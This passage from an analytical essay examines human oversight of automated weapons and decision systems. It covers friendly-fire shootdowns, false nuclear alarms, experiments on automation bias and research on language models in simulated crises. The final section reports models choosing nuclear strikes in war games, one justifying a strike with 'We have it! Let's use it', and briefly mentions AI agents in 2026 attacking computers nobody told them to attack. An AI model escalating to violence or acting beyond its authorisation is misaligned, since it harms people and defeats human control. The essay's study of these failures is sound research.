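On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 board of inquiry found that the battery's software had classed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, whether or not Iraq had them. The crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no answer, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They could not see the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment had not yet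 arrived. The board also noted that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after the software falsely reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado shootdown, crews had put their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false missile appeared, a command post ordered them to make the launchers ready, but not to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so carrying out that order was enough to make it fire.

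A January 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war, with eight successes and one probable success. The board blamed Patriot's friendly-fire accidents on unreliable identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, poor links between the batteries and other sensors, and procedures that did not suit the war. Designers had built Patriot for heavy missile attacks, so its operation was largely automatic and the Army trained operators to trust the software. But in Iraq there were few missiles and about 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft.

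Those figures illustrate the base-rate problem. Patriot hit two friendly aircraft in the whole campaign, a very low rate per flight. But it engaged only nine enemy missiles, so about 18% of the targets it fired on were friendly.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, complained of "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among Patriot crews. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the problem for years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had turned operators into supervisors of an automatic process without training them for that harder job. Crews get little practice at recognising wrong classifications because most of the ones they see are correct.

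Trust was probably only part of the problem. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to act, no link to the wider air picture and no IFF answer, so even if they had distrusted the classification, they had very little to check it against. A more sceptical crew might have held fire and saved two lives, but in a war with more Iraqi missiles, that scepticism could have got the battery destroyed. Telling crews to be vigilant doesn't do much unless they also get a second source of information.

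### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Two decades later the US Navy had much better networks, but their failure helped cause its next accident. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was directing air defence in the Red Sea for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The carrier's jets had just struck Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and cruise missiles. Within about a minute the Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One crew ejected just before the missile reached their jet. The other missile passed a plane length or two behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

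On board the Gettysburg, the first jet had appeared to be an anti-ship cruise missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the technical failures that the Navy's investigation found. The ship's IFF kept breaking down in several ways. It sometimes displayed out-of-date returns or failed to match returns with tracks that other ships had shared. Link 16, the data network on which aircraft report their positions, had been dropping out for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar.

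The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) writes that the Gettysburg deployed with known faults in its IFF, in Link 16 and in the system that lets ships share radar data. But a new shift had just taken over the ship's combat centre, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that these operators did not know about the IFF fault. A friendly jet that the IFF missed looked to them like an unknown one. Investigators described this as "expectation and false belief" that the systems were working, according to Air Force Times.

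The investigators still held the captain mainly responsible, because other information available to him indicated that the jets were friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reported that they judged his decision to fire unreasonable and criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy had relieved him of command in January 2025. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to too little joint training, weak cohesion and crew members who did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The summary leaves out the equipment faults, though naval officers discussed them with reporters.

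A person decided on each of these shots, and others in the strike group could have intervened. The investigation found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose. That would have been difficult because the launches were about a minute apart. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the strike group's watch officer didn't order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Supervisors cannot protect the second aircraft if they need five minutes to work out what happened to the first.

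An automatic system would have had the same bad IFF data and might have fired too. But it might have done better at testing its own instruments and marking old returns as old, which on the Gettysburg depended on one shift telling the next. The Navy found that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet. It has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. Both kinds of repair seem right, since the crew had faulty equipment and too little practice with the carrier. The two ships had operated together on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

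### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Much less information is public about the most recent of these shootdowns. On the night of 1 March 2026, US time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived. The next day, U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

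The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets, although many people had taken "air defences" to mean missile batteries on the ground. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays the report and adds that an Iranian drone had recently killed six US troops at a Kuwaiti port and that Kuwaiti forces were on edge. According to the Greek news site Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, the Journal relied on three people who knew the early findings, and Reuters could not confirm the account. Central Command declined to say whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved.

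The official and press accounts are compatible, because fighters are part of a country's air defences. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service lists all three jets as lost to friendly fire. This identifies who was to blame only in broad terms. No publicly reported investigation has yet explained why the Kuwaitis mistook the jets for Iranian ones.

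New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* asks whether people, software or both failed to recognise the jets' IFF signals. The question is fair, but a commentator raising it is not evidence that software failed. If the Journal is right that a trained pilot launched each missile himself, the accident would tell us little about automatic batteries and would count against the idea that a human decision reliably prevents friendly fire. But a ground station may have told him that the jets were hostile, and nobody outside the investigation knows what information that station had. Neither side should cite the case until the findings are published.

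### Two false attacks at NORAD

False warnings of nuclear attack have so far ended better than these shootdowns. Two of the best documented came from NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles) showed a large Soviet missile attack. The attack looked realistic because it was an exercise scenario. Test data, which most accounts describe as a training tape, had got into the live warning system. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Meanwhile, officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly. None had detected a launch, and the alarm was over within minutes.

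The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined the affair in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981). NORAD had been testing software on the computers that handled real warnings because it had nowhere else to test it. It later set up a separate test centre.

The second failure began in the early hours of 3 June 1980. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers concluded that the alarm was false because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the warning sensors had detected no launches. The false alarm recurred on 6 June, while engineers were trying to find the cause.

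Investigators traced the false warning to a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD's equipment continually sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip sometimes turned a zero into a two. NORAD changed the messages so that they no longer resembled an attack warning and added checks for corrupted data.

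Officers caught the 1980 error partly because the numbers made no sense. Checking for implausible numbers would have helped less in 1979, because the false attack came from an exercise that military planners had designed to be believable. Data from sensors unconnected to the exercise showed that the attack was false. An officer who could see only the combined picture on the screen would probably have taken longer to reject it.

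A computer could also have compared the number of missiles on the screen with the reports from each sensor and rejected the alarm in less than a second. NORAD's repair in 1980 included automatic checks. The NORAD cases are therefore better evidence for the value of independent data than of human judgement. They still count against giving a machine authority to retaliate based on a single stream of data.

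### What Stanislav Petrov did

The best-known false alarm happened in the Soviet Union on the night of 25 to 26 September 1983, when relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the shift at the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the new warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

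Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the warning false. He thought an American first strike would surely involve more than five missiles, and he did not trust a system that had entered service so recently. Operators watching the satellite's images could not see a missile. Ground radars did not confirm an attack either, although they could not have detected missiles until some minutes after launch. He also admitted that he had not been certain. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds.

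The false alarm is well established. General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence and warning forces, described it in the 1990s, and Petrov gave many interviews about it. But the full Soviet investigation has never become public. Much of the detail, including Petrov's thoughts and the exact sequence of events in the bunker, comes from what he remembered years later. He said that his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not keeping the log.

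People disagree about whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles. His job was to report on the satellite warning to people who would also receive radar data. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that one person could not have started or prevented a nuclear war, because the Soviet system required confirmation from several sources. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, has also doubted that the satellite alarm alone would have led to a launch. But Bruce Blair, a former US missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought the incident was the closest the United States had come to an accidental nuclear war. He feared that if the duty officer had reported a real attack, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide and might have ordered retaliation.

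Petrov seems at least to have stopped a false alarm from going up the chain of command as a real attack, at a time when such a report was dangerous. Nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. His judgement also depended on a guess about American strategy that happened to be right. A small strike aimed at Soviet leaders was possible, and an officer who reasoned the same way during one would have been wrong.

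### Who made the mistake, and who noticed

| Case | Machine's mistake | People's mistake | Did one correct the other in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Mostly none, though the displays were poor and one IFF signal was misleading | Reported a climb as a descent and did not check | No |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Classed a jet as an anti-radiation missile | Accepted the classification | No |
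| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Classed a jet as a ballistic missile | Readied launchers in automatic mode | No |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and data link failed | Did not know of the faults and missed other evidence | No |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | A pilot reportedly fired on three friendly jets | No |
| NORAD, 1979 | Displayed test data as an attack | Allowed test data into the live system | Yes, people checked the sensors |
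| NORAD, 1980 | A chip corrupted the number of missiles | None known during the alarm | Yes, people compared sources |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Registered sunlight as missile launches | None known during the alarm | Yes, Petrov reported a false alarm |

The cases in the table don't show that people are bad at stopping machines from firing interceptors and good at stopping nuclear war, because the outcome affected which cases were included. Shootdowns become famous because nobody corrected the mistake. If a Patriot operator overrode a wrong classification and the pilot landed safely, there was probably no inquiry and perhaps no record. The false nuclear warnings are in the table because people did correct them.

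Time explains only part of the difference. NORAD's officers resolved their alarms in minutes, and Rogers had about four minutes from the first warning. But NORAD's officers had working data from outside the faulty part of the system, which most of the crews lacked. The officers could also wait, because the president did not have to decide until the missiles were much closer, whereas Rogers believed that his ship would be hit if he waited.

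The Vincennes shootdown complicates this explanation, because correct data was on a console in front of the officer who needed it, and independent information helps only if somebody looks at it. Some of the evidence that the jets were friendly had also reached the Gettysburg.

### How much a few near-misses can prove

Near-misses can prove that a kind of failure is possible. A false warning in 1980 showed that the failure of a cheap chip could lead bomber crews to start their engines. Near-misses can also show which safeguard worked on that occasion, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a disaster was or whether the same safeguard will work next time.

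People caught all four of the serious false nuclear alarms described here, counting 3 and 6 June 1980 separately, but four cases are weak evidence that people catch such alarms reliably. If each alarm independently had a 53% chance of fooling them, they would still catch four in a row about one time in 20. The record is therefore consistent with a failure rate anywhere from near zero to about one in two.

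Minor alarms were much more common. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that US warning systems had produced 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess as possible attacks. Officers rejected all of them. By the same calculation, 147 successes rule out a failure rate much above 2% per alarm, but a 2% rate would still mean about two failures a year. Such a failure would have brought in more senior people and would not have started a war by itself, which is reassuring as long as those people use different information.

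*A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that there is no known case of accidental war, and that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. This is some evidence that governments are more careful than stories of such accidents suggest. The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence, because if a false alarm had started one, there might be nobody left to record it.

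Public records on conventional air defence don't show how often automatic modes worked. One of the few public counts is of the nine missiles Patriot engaged in 2003, and it doesn't separate automatic shots from others. Houthi forces tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times between October 2023 and the night of the Gettysburg accident, according to Air Force Times, so the crews must have made many correct decisions. Near-accidents also go uncounted. When the military was investigating whether friendly fire had brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, a US official told CNN that near-fratricides had been common there, as The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reported. Without counts of both successes and near-accidents, no one can calculate whether an automatic mode makes more mistakes than a crew.

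The investigators worked for the forces they were investigating, knew the outcome, and published only part of what they found. The standard they chose could decide the verdict. Crowe judged Rogers by what was in his mind at the time and found his decision reasonable, while the Gettysburg's investigators judged her captain by all the information available to him and found his decision wrong. If each had used the other's standard, they might have judged Rogers more harshly and the Gettysburg's captain more leniently on the same facts.

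Most of these machines also followed rules written by engineers, and a modern AI system may fail differently. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* explains that rule-based systems can be reliable in predictable settings but often do badly in new ones. Systems that learn from data may cope with more variety, but an enemy can craft an input that they misidentify with high confidence. The faulty chip of 1980 produced numbers that looked absurd, which helped people notice the error. An AI system that wrongly reported an attack might produce a consistent track, a plausible missile type and a high confidence score, giving the officer checking it much less reason to be suspicious.

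## Experiments with people who supervise machines

A person who approves or vetoes a machine's actions makes it safer only by noticing its mistakes. The earlier rule for delegation included *r*, the share of a machine's false actions that a human reviewer would stop, but its values there were invented. Experiments can provide rough estimates of *r*, because the researchers control the machine's answers and know which are wrong.

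Supervisors can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Either tendency could kill people in missile defence, since a crew might approve a shot at an airliner or veto a shot at a real missile.

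### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had volunteers play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, the volunteers saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its own answer, and the volunteers could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the robot's answers were random.

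The 135 people in the first experiment changed their answer 58% of the time when the robot contradicted them, and the 423 people in an online repeat did so 67% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the repeat. They also reversed the decision to fire or hold fire in about two-thirds of these cases, although the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

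Giving way to the robot was more reasonable than it sounds. The volunteers could not see the symbol again, nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, and in the repeat experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Giving way would have been sensible if the robot had really been right 80% of the time. But the volunteers had no way to check the robot's answers, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had the same problem. The volunteers were not soldiers or police, and the task did not resemble real targeting, so the percentages should not be applied to a missile battery.

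### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

A much larger experiment used a task closer to air defence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing and tail shape, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser gave an opinion, and participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether it was right.

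People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice in about 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

That may be right, but the main result is how often participants changed their answers, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants also did little better than chance in the practice rounds, getting an average of 2.65 out of 5 right when guessing would have scored 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

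A repeat with future army officers does measure mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results from the same test, given in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

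These figures make supervision look better than it was, because they seem to include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. The practice rounds, of which cadets got 77% right and civilians 52%, allow a rough correction. If first answers in the test were about as accurate, cadets answered correctly and kept their answer in about 69% of the rounds where the AI was wrong, and civilians in about 34%. These estimates of *r* are probably too high, because practice had no time limit. They also suggest that the cadets did better mainly because they were better at recognising aircraft, and less because they resisted the AI.

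Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the civilians took the test three years before the cadets. Cadets taking a 12-minute survey may also behave differently from officers in a combat centre. The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but that figure is not a useful measure because it appears to count people who were already right and kept their answer.

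In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm, which neither aircraft study could measure. They used students in a simple flight simulator. Students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without one, who had to watch the instruments themselves, missed about 3%. A missile crew that waits for its software to report a threat is in the same position as the students with the aid.

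### Checking a face match

Reviewing a face match means comparing photographs of strangers, and people get 20% to 30% of standard test pairs wrong, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). The study's 129 American participants judged 78 pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. They first answered alone, then saw a simulated recognition system's result and gave a final answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

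The system's help made people more accurate, most of all when they had little time. When the system was wrong, its help made them less accurate at every speed. On average, people with the system's help still did worse than the system would have done alone, because they failed to correct its mistakes and overruled it when it was right. The test was harsh in that the faces disappeared before anyone answered. Each person also saw only six machine errors, and a preliminary version with an easier set of faces found the same pattern, but the result was not statistically significant.

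A reviewer's value can be worked out from three numbers. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review improves overall accuracy only if:

e·c > (1−e)·w

Suppose a system is wrong 7.7% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors. Review reduces total errors only if the reviewer overturns fewer than about 4% of the system's correct answers. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 times, the limit is about 1 in 2,000. These limits treat all mistakes as equally bad, which police should not do. A department that considers a wrongful arrest ten times worse than a missed suspect could accept ten times as many mistaken rejections from a reviewer whose only job is to reject false matches.

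Seeing an earlier decision about whether two faces match changes how similar they look. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate pairs of faces, some already labelled with someone else's decision. The labels shifted ratings by about the same amount whether volunteers were told the decision came from a computer or a person. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the effect grew when masks hid part of the face, which suggests that reviewers rely more on the machine when they are less able to check its decision themselves.

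Police searches are harder still, because the software usually returns a list of similar faces rather than a single pair. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues tested people on such lists, using a system that screens passport applications. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, perhaps because someone who approves a false match rarely finds out. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points, but a detective who reviews a list before an arrest, as in the wrongful arrests described later, is unlikely to be a specialist examiner.

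### Officials who did not defer

Three Dutch experiments on public administration look more reassuring at first, because participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports two experiments with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

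In the second experiment, participants followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority, whatever the prediction's source. The civil servants showed no such pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The researchers suspect the scandal had made the civil servants more careful.

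The result is good evidence against the idea that computers influence people more than human advisers do. It doesn't show that officials catch a computer's errors, since they may follow a mistaken human just as often. Soldiers also seem to treat the two kinds of adviser alike. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then said how they would trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. Advice to minimise total deaths changed the answers of 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human. Of the 30 who changed, 28 moved again when the same adviser recommended the opposite. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measures influence and not error, but it suggests that people may not hold a judgement firmly once an adviser questions it.

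Interviews suggest that real officials are more independent. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, found that front-line officials mostly combined an algorithm's output with their own judgement, sometimes ignored it and rarely deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence for this, however, because people who defer without noticing will not report it.

### Why better automation is harder to supervise

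Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about factories and power stations. Designers automate the work because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operator must take over when something unusual has gone wrong. This takes more skill than routine work, but the operator no longer does the routine work that kept those skills up. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer has the job because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the operator who approves its decisions cannot check them as they are made, and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

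Her argument implies that the most reliable systems need the most investment in training the people who supervise them, whereas a finance ministry would expect them to need the least. Later experiments support several parts of her argument.

Rare errors are harder to notice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An officer who reviews 100 matches a day from a system that is wrong once in 1,000 times would encounter one error about every ten days.

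People miss more of an automatic system's failures when they have other tasks to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers noticed about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and 82% when its reliability varied between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people noticed nearly all the failures. The crew of the Vincennes could not give the approaching airliner their full attention because they were also fighting gunboats.

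Evidence on lost skill comes mainly from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the centres introduced AI. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall. People can also learn a machine's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that volunteers who had used a biased AI to classify images kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

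Social pressure can also discourage people from overruling a machine, though the laboratory evidence for this is thin. In Holbrook's online experiment, robots that talked and reacted changed people's minds only slightly more often than one that displayed text (68% or 69% against 65%). The pressure is probably stronger at work. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A supervisor on the loop can let a machine continue by doing nothing, but has to make a decision to stop it, which others can criticise. Managers could change this by making supervisors answer for the accuracy of their decisions. In another experiment (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who had to do so made fewer errors.

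### Ways to catch more errors

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the machine's answer isn't enough to stop them from deferring to it. The volunteers in the drone, aircraft and face-matching experiments all judged first, and many still deferred. But recording the first answer could be useful, because a department could then send every disagreement with the machine to somebody else before acting.

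It may be better never to show the reviewer the machine's answer. Phillips and colleagues (2018) collected separate judgements of difficult face pairs from specialist examiners and from recognition algorithms, then averaged them. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. Combining them helps because people and software tend to make different mistakes. An examiner who has seen the software's answer may start to copy it, which would reduce this benefit.

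A second reviewer adds little when both rely on the same screen. Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulator. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automated system or miss an event it had not reported.

Training has had partial success. In that crew experiment, teaching people about automation bias reduced how many wrong instructions they followed but not how many unreported events they missed. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience a decision aid's rare failures during training. Those participants then checked its advice more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk.

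Telling people how far to trust a system can also help, if the information is accurate and they pay attention to it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 pilots a simulated aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft, and those who saw the aid's changing level of confidence stalled the aircraft less often. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as fully tested as for one described as still being tested. In the nine-country survey, the same description of an AI made a difference of less than two percentage points.

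Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think about an AI's advice, such as imposing a delay or showing the advice only on request. Among 199 participants planning healthy meals, these measures reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations of its advice did. Participants liked the most effective versions least, so an agency that chooses software based on its staff's preferences may well choose less effective software.

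Nearly all these remedies take time. A police force can usually give a specialist an hour to examine a face without seeing the computer's result. In a boost-phase intercept, the person has about 30 seconds at best, so only training and a better display would still help.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, thinks laws that require human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expected of people with the evidence on what people can do. He concluded that most reviewers cannot provide the oversight required. The rules then give false reassurance, let agencies adopt faulty systems they could not otherwise defend, and shift the blame from those who chose the system to the employee who approved its output.

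The experiments mostly support his claim about ability, though ability varies widely. By the rough estimate above, the cadets stopped about twice as many of the AI's errors as the civilians, and specialist examiners clearly outperform passport officers. No experiment described here tests whether oversight rules lead governments to buy worse systems. That claim needs evidence from purchasing decisions. It is at least plausible, because governments can easily answer critics by saying that "a human makes the final decision", and few critics ask how often the human disagrees with the system.

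*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to talks on autonomous weapons, which acknowledged that an operator who reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment". The delegation used this to argue against insisting on direct human control, adding that automation could itself put human judgement into effect. The same observation can also support stricter limits on machines.

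Green's critics reply that bad oversight is a reason to design it better. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. Laux (2023) proposes that institutions should not trust overseers either, and should check their work. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Green also wants machines to be supervised. He wants an agency to show, before adopting a system, that the system is suitable and the planned oversight works, and then to submit that case for public approval.

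Agencies could run such a test now. Airport scanners already insert images of fake weapons among those of real bags to see whether staff notice. A police force could similarly mix known false matches into its reviewers' work and publish how many they catch, along with how many correct matches they reject. A missile defence command would need a separate simulator, to avoid another false alarm like NORAD's in 1979. If reviewers stop few of the machine's errors and better design doesn't help, the agency should classify the system as having a human out of the loop and decide whether it is acceptable on that basis. Phalanx might be acceptable because its task is so limited, but software that sends police to arrest people on a face match should not be.

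## How current AI models behave when given authority

If human supervisors often miss a machine's mistakes, how the machine behaves when nobody stops it matters a great deal. Researchers have studied this mainly with language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions, plan and write code. Some evidence comes from simulated crises in which language models play governments. The rest comes from 2026, when several AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack.

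### How a crisis simulation works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulation that later studies take as their starting point. Eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country with a history, goals that sometimes conflicted with its neighbours' goals, and statistics such as military capacity and GDP. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each copy wrote its private reasoning, then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peaceful diplomacy to nuclear attack, and could also send messages. Another language model then described the consequences. The instructions told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

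The researchers scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict. De-escalation scored −2 points, a routine action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. A country's score for the day was the sum of its actions' scores, so a country that opened peace talks and attacked another country on the same day would score 26.

Five models each played ten games from each of three starting points: peace, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack. Average escalation scores rose from start to end in every condition, though most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26 when starting from peace, and the eight countries it controlled together launched about one nuclear strike per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear strikes for about 7%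 of its actions, and once justified a strike with "We have it! Let's use it."

A model can have a higher escalation score than another while using less violence. In scenarios that started from peace, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama 2 averaged 4.4, yet Llama 2 used violence and occasionally nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 used neither. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, and its frequent posturing added up to a higher score. How often a model used violence therefore matters more than its total score when deciding whether to trust it with weapons.

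### Nuclear war in a game and on a questionnaire

Those models date from 2023. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an action and secretly chose one to take, which could be the same. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe. Only the player who had the accident knew it was accidental.

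In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, and in 76% at least one side threatened a full strategic attack. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games but never went to all-out war. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less severe and the accident rule escalated that to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

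*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less support for using nuclear weapons. International relations experts wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers work at a Washington think tank and at Scale AI, which has developed military decision software. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state to take no forceful action, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, for 380,560 answers in all. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of these answers, depending on the model.

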